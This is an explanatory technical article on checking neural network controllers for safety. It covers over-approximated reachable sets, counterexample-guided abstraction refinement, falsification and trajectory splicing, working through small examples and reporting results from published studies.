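# Using simulated failures to refine reachability analysis of neural network controllers

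## What does a reachability check of a neural controller prove, and why is it often inconclusive?

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. At regular intervals it reads the system's state (a drone's position and speed, say) and computes the next command. Engineers train the network on examples, so they have no full written description of what it does and need another way to check whether it could steer the system into a dangerous state. One way is reachability analysis, which computes, for each moment up to a fixed horizon, a set containing every state the system could be in. If none of these sets overlaps the dangerous states, the system is safe up to that horizon from every permitted starting state. Simulation cannot prove this because it tests starting states one at a time, and there are infinitely many.

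In practice, the computed sets of reachable states are larger than the true ones. They often overlap the dangerous states only because of this excess, in which case the check neither proves safety nor finds a failure. Some researchers therefore also simulate the system from chosen starting states and use the runs, especially failures and near misses, to decide where the sets need more precision.

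### The loop and its reachable sets

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Plant and network together form a neural feedback loop, in which each acts on the other step after step: the network's command changes the state, and the new state is the network's next input. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write one round of the loop as

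$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t; \pi)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ is the network, and $f$ covers both the network's command and the plant's response to it. Anyone who wants to check the loop has to supply a starting set $X_0$, an unsafe set and a number of steps $N$. The reachable set $R_t$ consists of all states the loop can be in at step $t$, from any state in $X_0$. It follows from a recursion:

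$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = f(R_t; \pi)$$

The loop is safe over $N$ steps if none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_N$ contains an unsafe state.

An example with one state variable can be worked out by hand. The plant is $x_1 = x_0 + u$ and the controller is $u = -\max(0, x_0)$, a network with one ReLU unit (which passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero). Starting states lie in $[-1, 1]$, and any $x_1$ at or above 0.5 is unsafe. The controller cancels a positive state and leaves a negative one unchanged, so $x_1 = \min(x_0, 0)$. The true reachable set after one step is $[-1, 0]$, so the loop is safe.

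Open-loop verification checks the network by itself on one set of inputs. This usually can't establish that the controlled system is safe, because it requires a specification of what the network should output, and usually there is none. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about aviation, where certification standards expect a complete specification for every component. A trained network comes only with example data, which specify its behaviour at isolated points. The paper therefore uses closed-loop verification, which checks the network and the system it controls together over many steps.

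Exact reachable sets cannot be computed for most realistic loops. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable once the plant is nonlinear, whatever the controller, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Some loops with ReLU networks do admit exact sets, but these become unwieldy. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks with internal memory, the complexity of the exact set grows with the number of ReLU units whose input could be either positive or negative. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

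Tools therefore compute an over-approximation $\bar R_t$, a set that is certain to contain $R_t$ but usually contains unreachable states as well. Most work one step at a time. They bound the network's commands and the plant's response for all states in the current set, enclose the result in a simple shape such as a box, and use that shape as the input set for the next step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) expresses one such step as a list of linear inequalities that every successor state must satisfy. If the plant moves in continuous time, a run could enter the unsafe set between two commands and leave it again. To account for this, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's command at the start of each control interval, then encloses the plant's motion through the whole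 interval with that command held constant.

### Three verdicts

The check proves the loop safe if no computed set $\bar R_t$ touches the unsafe set, because each computed set is an over-approximation that contains the true one. A confirmed failure is a concrete run of the real loop, from a permitted starting state, that enters the unsafe set. The check is inconclusive when a computed set touches the unsafe set but no real failure has been found. The names for these three outcomes vary. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*), while Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, gives the possible answers as yes, no and unsure.

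An overlap between the computed set and the unsafe set proves nothing, because the computed set includes both states that occur and states that don't, and the check can't tell them apart. In the example, the coarsest check first bounds the command $u$, which lies in $[-1, 0]$ for starts in $[-1, 1]$. Adding the two intervals puts $x_1$ in $[-2, 1]$. That interval includes the values from 0.5 to 1, so the check is inconclusive even though the loop is safe.

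Clavière and colleagues met a purely geometric version of the same problem in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which they studied in a version that uses neural networks to choose among five turn rates once a second. A run starts when another aircraft appears somewhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the drone, and it fails if that aircraft comes within 500 feet. A single box around all the starting positions also contains the centre of the circle, which is a collision, so the check is inconclusive before either aircraft has moved. They avoided this by dividing the starting set into 198,764 cells and dividing a cell again, at most twice, wherever the proof failed. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting set, but for only around 75% of encounters from the left or right. The check was inconclusive for the other 9.7%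 of the starting set, which may contain collisions or may be perfectly safe. They left a search for actual collisions to future work.

Whether a check is inconclusive depends on the verification method as much as on the controller and the system it controls. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares several methods on a task with six state variables, controlling the attitude of a rigid body over 30 steps. Three of them certified the requirement in 2.4 to 20 seconds, while another was inconclusive.

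A verdict of "proved safe" is strong, but it covers only the mathematical model of the plant, the given starting set and the given horizon. The ACAS Xu proof assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, that the other aircraft never turns, and that the encounter ends within 20 seconds. Everett and colleagues include sensor noise and disturbances, provided that each stays within known limits. A proof for a discrete-time model does not cover what happens between time steps, and Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier ACAS Xu analysis as not fully sound for this reason.

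Falsification finds confirmed failures by searching simulated runs for one that violates the safety requirement. The search scores each run by its safety margin, which is how far the run stays from violating the requirement and is negative when the run violates it. In the example the margin is $0.5 - x_1$. A start at $-1$ has a margin of 1.5, and every start from 0 to 1 ends at $x_1 = 0$ with a margin of 0.5, the smallest this loop can produce. A safe run with a small margin is a near miss. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN begins with such a search. It takes a large batch of candidate inputs, moves each one in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves any that leave the permitted set back into it. The check ends if the search finds a violating input. Otherwise the question stays open, because the search may have missed a violating run.

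### Where the excess comes from

Much of the excess in the computed sets comes from relaxing the network and from losing the dependence between state and control.

A relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simple upper and lower bounds. Tools use it because a linear function is easy to maximise over a set and a neural network is not. For a ReLU unit whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $h$, with $l$ negative and $h$ positive, Li and colleagues give the bounds

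$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The output of a ReLU unit is a bent line in its input $z$, and the relaxation replaces that line with the region between two straight lines. If $z$ cannot change sign over its range $[l, h]$, the unit is linear there and the bounds are exact. Otherwise the bounds loosen as the range widens. At $z = 0$ the upper bound exceeds the true value by $-hl/(h-l)$, which is 0.5 for inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and 0.05 for inputs in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. CROWN, the method underlying alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these bounds across layers to get two linear functions of the network's input, one that bounds the output from above and one from below. Interval propagation takes less computation, but its bounds are looser because it passes a separate range through each unit and ignores how the units depend on each other.

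The coarse check in the example has no relaxation error, since the range $[-1, 0]$ for $u$ is exact. Its error comes from adding any state in $[-1, 1]$ to any command in $[-1, 0]$. Reaching $x_1 = 1$ requires a start at 1 and a command of 0, but the network's command at that start is $-1$. Reaching $-2$ requires a start at $-1$ and a command of $-1$, which the network gives only when the start is 1. Everett and colleagues object to this kind of check for the same reason: it applies both extreme commands at every state, which no controller does except in contrived cases.

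Their remedy is to write the command in the plant equation as a function of the state. In the example, the relaxation with $\alpha = 0$ gives $-(x_0 + 1)/2 \le u \le 0$. Adding $x_0$ gives $(x_0 - 1)/2 \le x_1 \le x_0$, so $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. The lower end is now exact, but the upper end is still 1, so the result is still inconclusive. This time the relaxation alone is responsible, because the flat bound $u \le 0$ allows a command of zero even at $x_0 = 1$. Refinement can address either weakness, by choosing a different $\alpha$ or by splitting the starting set into cells with narrower ranges.

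Everett and colleagues measured both effects on a double integrator, a textbook system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose control input is an acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLU units, and the check ran for five steps. Their error measure is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus one, so it is zero when the two areas are equal.

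| Method | Network and plant | Treatment of the network | Error | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | bounded separately | linear relaxation | 654,556 | 0.023 s |
| CL-SG-IBP | bounded separately | intervals, with splitting of the network's inputs | 70,218 | 0.888 s |
| Reach-LP | bounded together | linear relaxation | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Reach-SDP | bounded together | semidefinite relaxation (tighter, costlier) | 207 | 42.57 s |

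CL-CROWN and Reach-LP use the same relaxation, but CL-CROWN loses the link between state and command, which makes its error about 400 times larger and saves no time. CL-SG-IBP splits the network's inputs to get a better range of commands, but its error is still 70,218. When the link is kept, a tighter relaxation cuts the error by a further factor of about eight but takes far longer. These figures come from one small plant and one tiny network, and CL-CROWN is a deliberately simple baseline, so the exact ratios are unlikely to hold elsewhere. The ranking is easier to trust because the example shows the same mechanism.

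A nonlinear plant adds further over-approximation, because the tool has to relax the plant's equations too. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encloses each nonlinear function of the plant between piecewise linear bounds, then finds the extreme next states by solving one optimisation problem that combines these bounds with the network. Everett and colleagues report comparatively loose sets for an oscillator with a cubic term, even though they bounded the network and plant together.

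### How the excess grows over time

Everett names a basic difficulty of feedback, which is that any overestimate of the network's outputs passes through the plant into the network's next inputs and compounds. Continuing the coarse check of the example shows the effect. From $x_1$ in $[-2, 1]$, the command again lies in $[-1, 0]$, so $x_2$ lies in $[-3, 1]$ and $x_3$ in $[-4, 1]$. The true set stays at $[-1, 0]$, with width 1, while the computed widths are 3, 4 and 5. In the version that keeps the link, the bounds map $[-1, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$ at every step, so the excess stops growing but never shrinks enough for a proof.

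Larger loops can accumulate excess in other ways too. A bigger input set widens the ranges of the ReLU units, which loosens the relaxation and makes the next set bigger still. The enclosing shape can also add excess. If position and velocity always rise together, the true set is a thin diagonal strip, and a box around it includes states, such as high position with low velocity, that no run reaches. The next step starts from those states too. In the double-integrator experiment, every method became looser as the number of steps increased, including those that bound the network and plant together.

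Reachability over many steps can be computed concretely or symbolically. Concrete reachability encloses the set anew at each step, which typically adds uncertainty every time, as *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) explains. Symbolic reachability represents several steps at once, so each later state remains tied to the starting state it came from. This gives tighter sets, but the problem grows with every step included, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* names scalability as the main obstacle. *Closing the Loop* therefore uses concrete reachability by default and symbolic reachability as a tighter refinement.

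## How does counterexample-guided refinement work, and how did it reach control systems?

Tighter sets take more computation, so a tool should add precision only where the check fails. Researchers who verify chip designs already had a procedure for this, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A counterexample is a run that violates the requirement. The procedure takes a counterexample from a crude model of the system, tests whether the real system can produce it, and if not, makes the model just precise enough to exclude it.

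### The loop in model checking

Model checking explores every state that a finite system, such as a chip design, can reach to determine whether the system meets a requirement. Each extra variable multiplies the number of states, so large designs have too many to explore. Engineers therefore check a smaller abstract model, which groups many states into one. They still did this grouping mostly by hand in 2000, when Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented an automatic method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*.

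Their abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if any state in A can move to any state in B. Every real run therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, so if no abstract run violates the requirement, no real run does. But a violation in the abstract model doesn't prove that the real system can violate the requirement, just as an overlap with the unsafe set in reachability analysis doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. The paper illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into one state, "go", the abstract model has a transition from "go" to itself, because green moves to yellow. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does. An abstract run like this, with no real counterpart, is called a spurious counterexample.

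The first abstraction comes from the text of the program. Two states go into the same group if every condition in the program and the requirement has the same truth value in both. Suppose a program has two variables $x$ and $y$, each 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions are $x = y$, $x < y$ and $y = 2$. The nine combinations of values then fall into five groups.

The model checker explores this abstract model. If it finds no violation, the real system is correct and the procedure stops. Otherwise it returns an abstract counterexample, which for a simple path is a sequence of groups $C_1, \dots, C_n$. To test whether a real run passes through these groups in this order, the procedure computes

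$$S_1 = C_1 \cap I, \qquad S_i = \mathrm{succ}(S_{i-1}) \cap C_i$$

where $I$ is the set of initial states and $\mathrm{succ}(S)$ contains every state the system can reach from $S$ in one transition. The counterexample is real if none of these sets is empty. If one is empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last non-empty set marks the place where it breaks down.

In one of the paper's examples, a program has twelve states in four groups, $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$, $\{7,8,9\}$ and $\{10,11,12\}$, and the abstract counterexample passes through all four. The test gives $S_1 = \{1,2,3\}$, $S_2 = \{4,5,6\}$, $S_3 = \{9\}$ and an empty $S_4$. Real runs reach state 9 but cannot continue to the last group. The abstract model allows that move only because state 7, which no real run reaches, is in the same group as state 9 and has a transition into the last group. Refinement puts 7 and 9 into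 different groups so that this counterexample cannot recur, and the model checker runs again.

State 8 is neither reachable nor connected to the last group, so it could go on either side. Choices like this make refinement hard. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it in general. They use a fast heuristic that puts states like 8 with states like 7. The heuristic may create more groups than necessary, but it always removes the counterexample. The loop must end because each refinement splits a group and a finite system has finitely many states.

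The main trial was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, on which two leading model checkers failed. The new method simplified 144 variables in its first abstraction, refined it three times and found a previously unknown bug. On five smaller benchmarks, the benefit depended on size. The largest took about a quarter of the time that a conventional reduction needed, while the two quickest took about the same time with both methods.

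### Continuous motion

A controlled machine often has both continuous variables, such as speed, and discrete modes, such as the gear. Such hybrid systems have infinitely many states. *Verification of Hybrid Systems Based on Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) extended the refinement loop to them, and *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* later gave a longer account. The loop starts with an abstraction that ignores continuous motion and has one abstract state per mode, except that the initial mode has two, one for the permitted starting states and one for the rest.

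Testing a counterexample uses the same recursion, but $\mathrm{succ}(S)$ is now the set of states the system can reach from $S$ by moving continuously within one mode and then switching to the next. Computing this set is a reachability problem, and for most hybrid systems a tool can only over-approximate it. If the over-approximation is empty at some transition, no real run makes that transition, and the tool deletes it from the abstract model. If it covers only part of the next abstract state, the tool splits that state into the part that may be reachable and the part that certainly isn't.

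The worked example is a car that drives at constant speed along a road beside a canal. When it strays onto the border, the controller turns it back and then straightens it. The abstract model initially allows the path "start, left border, canal". To test this path, the tool encloses the car's possible motion in polyhedra and splits the left-border state into the positions and headings the car can have on entering the border and those it can't. An optimisation then shows that every run from the reachable part stays some distance from the canal, so the tool deletes the transition between them. After two more counterexamples, no abstract path leads to the canal, which proves the car safe for all permitted starts.

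The polyhedra are precise but slow to compute, so the tool first tries the optimisation, which is faster but only determines whether a run between two sets is possible. The prototype also tests short pieces of a counterexample before the whole path. If the system cannot pass through three consecutive abstract states, every path that contains that sequence is impossible, so one test rules out all of those paths. The prototype ran on the car and on an adaptive cruise control with four gears, where the unsafe mode is a collision with the vehicle ahead. The comparison tool was CheckMate, an existing model checker for hybrid systems.

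| Method | Car steering | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | not run | 728 s |
| Whole paths, polyhedra only | 3 counterexamples, 185 s | not run |
| Whole paths, optimisation first | 3 counterexamples, 69 s | 46 counterexamples, 495 s |
| Short pieces first | 2 counterexamples, 20 s | 10 counterexamples, 43 s |

When short pieces were checked first, each proof needed the polyhedra only once. Two examples with three continuous variables each are weak evidence about larger systems, but the reason for the gain is general. Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments* that computing successors takes a lot of computation in hybrid systems, unlike in discrete ones, so it helps to refute a counterexample with as few of these computations as possible.

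Other groups applied the loop to other kinds of abstraction. In predicate abstraction, each abstract state is defined by which conditions on a list are true of the variables. Alur, Dang and Ivančić, in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, worked on finding suitable conditions automatically for systems with linear dynamics. Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues (2013), in *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, kept continuous variables in the abstract models, so each abstraction is itself a simpler hybrid system.

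Unlike the finite loop, the loop for continuous motion may run forever, because there may be no finite abstraction that settles the question. It may also end with a counterexample that the tool can neither refute nor confirm, because the sets used in the test are too large. Clarke and colleagues suggest following such a path with under-approximations, where a non-empty set at the end would confirm a real failure. They also argue that, when the over-approximations are tight, a counterexample that survives the test shows that the system comes very close to failing, and that it may be better to redesign it. But the sets that Everett and colleagues computed for their small neural loop were far from tight, so a surviving counterexample there would show very little about the controller.

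### Joining simulated segments

Engineers also want a concrete failing run that they can replay and examine, and an abstract counterexample does not supply one. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, start from the sequence of modes in an abstract counterexample and simulate a separate segment of motion in each mode. The first segment starts in the permitted set and the last one ends in the unsafe set, but there are gaps in between. An optimiser then shifts the starting point and duration of every segment to reduce

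$$\text{cost} = \sum_j d(\text{end of segment } j,\ \text{start of segment } j+1)$$

where $d$ is a distance and the end point includes any jump that occurs when the mode changes. At zero cost the segments form one real run. In practice the method stops at a small tolerance and confirms the failure by simulating the whole run from its starting point. Short segments suit an optimiser because the motion within one mode varies smoothly with its starting point, whereas a small change at the start of a complete run can alter which modes the run visits.

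In one test, a bouncing ball had to reach a square 0.1 units wide about 330 units away. A reachability tool had shown that the ball might get there, and that it would need exactly five bounces. Three of 100,000 random simulations reached the square, and running them all took about 21 minutes. S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool that searches complete runs for a negative safety margin, found nothing in an hour. Splicing took two seconds to find a failing run, meaning one that reached the square. On a benchmark in which a particle crosses a grid of 625 cells with different dynamics, splicing took 0.3 to 8 seconds per requirement, while S-TaLiRo took 474 to 2,443 seconds. The comparison favors splicing, because a user helped to narrow down the mode sequences and the reported times cover only sequences that led to a failure.

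Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, removed the need for a given mode sequence and for equations of the plant. Their method divides the state space into cells without listing them all. It simulates random states from each cell it reaches for a short time and records the cells where they end, which gives a graph of connected cells. A path through this graph from a starting cell to an unsafe one is an abstract counterexample. It corresponds to a chain of simulated segments with gaps of at most twice the cell size $\varepsilon$, so the gaps in a chain of $N$ segments total at most $2N\varepsilon$. The method picks the paths with the smallest gaps and simulates complete runs from their starting cells. If no run fails, it shrinks the cells and searches again from those starting cells only.

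This is the refinement loop with simulation instead of reachable sets. It can no longer prove safety, because random sampling can miss transitions. With 59 samples per cell, the search has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a transition that a random state in the cell has a 5 per cent chance of making. It will almost certainly miss a transition that only one state in the cell makes.

Shrinking gaps don't guarantee a real failure either. In one of the paper's examples, a system moves until it meets a line and then stops for good. One segment can end just before the line and the next can start just beyond it. The gap between them shrinks towards zero as the cells shrink, but no real run crosses the line.

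The method was tried on 21 requirements, for systems with up to 14 state variables, including an engine controller and a quadcopter. It found a failure within an hour in all ten attempts at every requirement, while S-TaLiRo did so for 13 of them. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because S-TaLiRo ran on one thread and the new method on four, and because the requirements were hard to violate by random testing. *Falsification of hybrid systems with symbolic reachability analysis and trajectory splicing*, by Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, later reintroduced reachable sets and combined them with splicing.

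### Counterexamples from the model and runs from outside

In the original refinement method, the counterexample comes from the abstraction. If it is spurious, the check finds a group that mixes states real runs can reach with states from which the counterexample could continue, and refinement splits that group. A falsifier tests the closed-loop system itself, so its runs don't come from the abstraction. A failing run proves the system unsafe, however crude the abstraction is. A safe run contains no bounds, so by itself it can't show which bound is too loose.

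The loop from the previous section, with $x_1 = \min(x_0, 0)$ and everything from 0.5 upwards unsafe, shows both cases. The check with linear bounds gives a spurious counterexample from $x_0 = 1$ to $x_1 = 1$, because of the flat bound $u \le 0$. Splitting the starting set at 0 removes the error. For starts in $[0, 1]$, the ReLU unit passes its input on unchanged, so the bounds are exact and $x_1 = 0$. For starts in $[-1, 0]$, the command is 0 and $x_1$ stays in $[-1, 0]$, so both cells are safe. A falsifier on the same loop would return some start between 0 and 1 with a margin of 0.5. A tool can learn about the bounds from that run only by comparing it with the computed sets.

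### What a neural controller adds

The split at 0 was easy to find because the network has one unit. Networks generally have no readable structure to guide refinement. A chip design has conditions that someone wrote for a reason, and the cruise control has gears and driving modes, so the first abstraction has a natural starting point. Ordinary control software has such structure too. In *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016) simulate the plant numerically but run the controller's code symbolically, following whole classes of inputs through it at once.

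The nearest equivalent in a ReLU network is whether each unit's input is positive or negative. The controller in Everett and colleagues' test had only ten units, enough for up to 1,024 combinations, and each further control step can multiply that number by 1,024. None of these conditions corresponds to anything an engineer had in mind. Researchers have nonetheless adapted the loop, using predicate abstraction for neural policies and simplified networks that they refine when a counterexample proves spurious.

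The other difficulty is that the network acts at every control step. In the car example, the longest counterexample has six transitions, and the car follows one known equation within each mode. The rigid-body task in *Closing the Loop* has 30 control steps. Following an abstract failure through it one step at a time requires bounding the network 30 times, each time over a set that already contains the excess from earlier steps. The test can therefore fail to refute a spurious counterexample for the same reason the original check was inconclusive. Even when the test succeeds, the step where the path breaks down may not be the one that caused the problem, because most of the width of a set that is too wide at step 30 may come from a loose bound at step 3.

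## What does a simulated run prove, and how is a real failure told from an artefact of approximation?

Simulated runs and computed sets support different conclusions, so a tool that combines them needs a way to check failures that appear only in the computed sets.

### What each kind of evidence proves

One failing run from a permitted starting state proves that the simulated model violates the requirement, unless the run relies on disturbances larger than the requirement allows. If the margin is only just below zero, the failure may be a rounding error in the simulation.

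A near miss leaves the verdict open, but it limits how loose the bounds can be in a successful proof. Let $m(x_0)$ be the safety margin of the run from $x_0$, and let $m^*$ be the smallest margin of any run from the starting set. Reachability analysis gives a lower bound $L$ on $m^*$, and each simulated run gives an upper bound:

$$L \le m^* \le m(x_0)$$

A proof of safety requires $L > 0$, so the gap between $L$ and $m^*$ must be smaller than $m^*$, and therefore smaller than the margin of every run found so far.

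In the running example, where the unsafe set begins at 0.5, the flat bound $u \le 0$ allows $x_1$ to reach 1, so $L = -0.5$. The smallest true margin is 0.5, so the gap is 1 and must shrink below 0.5. For a cell $[l, h]$ with $l < 0 < h$, the same bound gives $x_1 \le h$ while the true maximum is 0, so the gap is $h$. A split at 0.3 works because the left cell gives $x_1 \le 0.3$ and the right cell is exact. A split at $-0.2$ fails because the bound on the right cell still reaches 1. If the unsafe set began at 0.1, the smallest margin would be 0.1 and the split would have to lie between 0 and 0.1. On a larger system the smallest margin is unknown. If some run comes closer to the unsafe set than any simulated so far, the cells must be finer than the simulated runs suggest.

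Safe runs prove nothing about the initial states between those sampled, but they help show where the computed bounds are too wide. In the example, the simulated values of $x_1$ range from $-1$ to 0 and the computed ones from $-1$ to 1. The lower bound is therefore tight and the upper bound is probably loose, though the samples may have missed an initial state that reaches 1.

Safe runs can prove a system safe if a separate bound limits how fast neighbouring runs drift apart. *NeuralExplorer* (2020) describes simulation-driven methods that bound this sensitivity and build an over-approximation around the sampled runs. In the example, $x_1$ never changes by more than $x_0$ does. A run from $-0.5$ has a margin of 1, so every start less than 1 away is safe. A run from 0.6 has a margin of 0.5, so every start less than 0.5 away is safe. Together these ranges cover all of $[-1, 1]$, so the two runs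 prove the loop safe. The proof depends on a sensitivity bound that holds everywhere, which an estimate from samples wouldn't supply. The number of runs can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Computed sets can prove failure as well as safety. If the computed set at some step lies wholly inside the unsafe set, every start in the cell fails, because the computed set contains all the true states at that step. Suppose the unsafe set in the example were $x_1 \le -0.5$. For starts in $[-1, -0.6]$, the bounds are exact and $x_1$ lies in $[-1, -0.6]$, so all of these starts fail. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses this containment as the test for a violation when a tool computes bounds on a network's outputs. The test can miss failures, because a cell with both failing and safe starts never passes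 it.

### Testing a suspected failure

When a computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the tool can often extract a suspect, which is the starting state and commands that take the bounds furthest into the unsafe set. In the example, the suspect is $x_0 = 1$ with $u = 0$. When the system is simulated from $x_0 = 1$, the controller outputs $u = -1$ and the next state is $x_1 = 0$, so the suspected failure is spurious.

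This test takes a single run, but it clears only one start. Other starts in the same cell may still fail, and one of them may be close to the suspect. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio search from suspects when they check networks outside a control loop. Their tool VeriNet takes a spurious solution from a linear relaxation and moves it by gradient descent towards an input that really violates the requirement. This kind of search would fail in the example because the margin is 0.5 for every start between 0 and 1, so the gradient at $x_0 = 1$ is zero and gives no direction. A search that finds nothing does not settle whether the cell contains a real failure.

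An exact solver can check the whole cell by treating each ReLU unit as a choice between two linear pieces. It either returns a failing input or proves that none exists. In the example, the two cases from the earlier split at 0 are enough to prove the cell safe. But as Marzari and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units. An exact search over a whole run also needs a copy of the network for each control step. If the plant is nonlinear and the solver works with relaxed plant equations, any failing input it returns may also be spurious.

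A suspected failure is harder to check without a precise model. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) builds a network from a dataset to approximate the system, then searches the network for failures with gradient attacks or exact solvers. A failure found in the network is only suspected until the original system reproduces it. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) covers requirements about probabilities, which a single run can't settle. The counterexample is a set of paths whose combined probability is too high in a learned abstract model. A statistical test on the system decides whether the counterexample is spurious. If it is, the method looks for the transition whose learned and estimated probabilities differ most and refines the abstraction there.

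### Spurious moves and spurious decisions

A failing path can be spurious because it includes a move the system can't make or one the network wouldn't choose. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a refinement loop that treats these cases separately. Its systems are planning problems whose variables are all bounded integers. A ReLU network chooses an action from a fixed list based on the state, and an action may have more than one possible outcome.

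The method extends predicate abstraction, which groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy. The extended version, called policy predicate abstraction, dates from a 2022 paper. In it, one group has a transition to another only if the network chooses an action that leads there from some state in the first group. The tool checks this with a solver for logical constraints, one network decision at a time. Bounded model checking, the standard alternative, encodes a whole sequence of decisions at once, so it needs a copy of the network for each decision.

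In the 2022 version, people had to supply the conditions by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) names this as the method's most important limitation, along with its need for a formal model of the problem and full access to the network. The choice of conditions also had a large effect on running time, because too few made each solver call cover a large range of network inputs and take a long time, while too many made the number of groups grow very large. Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice with a loop that starts with no conditions and adds some each time a counterexample proves spurious.

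A robot on positions 0 to 9 starts at 3 and can either stay or jump four places to the right. Positions 6 to 9 are unsafe. Its network chooses to jump at positions 0, 1 and 2 and to stay everywhere else, so the robot stays at 3 and is safe. If the abstraction puts positions 0 to 5 into one group, the abstract model has a jump from that group to the unsafe one, because the network jumps from 2 to 6. Position 2 is the witness for this jump. The start is in the same group, so the abstract model has a failing path. That path relies on a spurious decision, because the robot could physically jump from 3 to 7 but the network wouldn't choose to.

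The tool tests an abstract failing path in two stages. It first ignores the network and uses the solver to look for a real path from a permitted start to an unsafe state with the same sequence of actions. If there is none, the moves are spurious, and the tool adds conditions that rule them out, as in ordinary refinement. If the solver finds a path, the tool runs the network on each of its states. The path is a confirmed failure if the network chooses the required action every time. Otherwise, the path's decision is spurious at the first state where the network chooses a different action.

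Vinzent and colleagues compare two ways to refine after a spurious decision:

- Concretization exclusion separates the state where the network disagreed from all other states. For the robot it adds the conditions $x \le 2$ and $x \ge 4$, which split the group into $\{0,1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4,5\}$.
- Witness splitting separates that state only from the witness. For the robot it adds $x > 2$, which splits the group into $\{0,1,2\}$ and $\{3,4,5\}$.

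Either split proves the robot safe, because the network never jumps from the group that now contains the start. If the disagreement comes later in a path, the tool also adds the matching condition for each earlier step. For example, $x > 5$ after a jump of four places becomes $x > 1$ before it. Without these extra conditions, the abstract model could group the two states together earlier in the path.

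The tool checks only one real path for each abstract counterexample, so it may call a counterexample spurious when another path with the same actions would have failed. The paper proves that the loop still ends with either a real failure or a proof of safety, because each refinement splits a group, as in the loop for chip designs.

They tested it on 27 cases from three planning domains. In one the network stacks blocks, in another it solves sliding-tile puzzles, and in the third it drives a truck across a bridge with limited capacity. Every network had two hidden layers, and each case had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. With witness splitting, the results depended strongly on network size:

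| Units per hidden layer | Proved safe | Confirmed unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The proofs took from 8.6 seconds to almost 12 hours. Concretization exclusion was faster than witness splitting on 11 mostly easier cases but solved three fewer overall. The search order mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The tool looks first at the abstract states most similar to an unsafe one, meaning those where the fewest conditions have a different truth value. Without this ordering, witness splitting solved seven fewer cases.

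Most refinements removed spurious moves, as expected when the loop starts with no conditions and has to build an abstraction. One sliding-tile proof needed 72 rounds, of which 14 dealt with spurious decisions. In the truck domain the proportions were reversed: in one case, 20 of 22 rounds dealt with spurious decisions. The reported practical limit is around 80 conditions, though two of the proofs used more than 120.

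For comparison, they encoded the same networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran several of its algorithms. None of them proved any case safe, but nuXmv did find all six failures in the unsafe cases. It was 10 to 22 times faster than the new tool on three of them, while the new tool was 11 to 190 times faster on the other three, the truck cases. All six failures took four steps or fewer, so the experiments don't show how well the method finds failures that take many steps to develop. nuXmv is also a weak baseline for safety proofs because it wasn't designed for neural networks.

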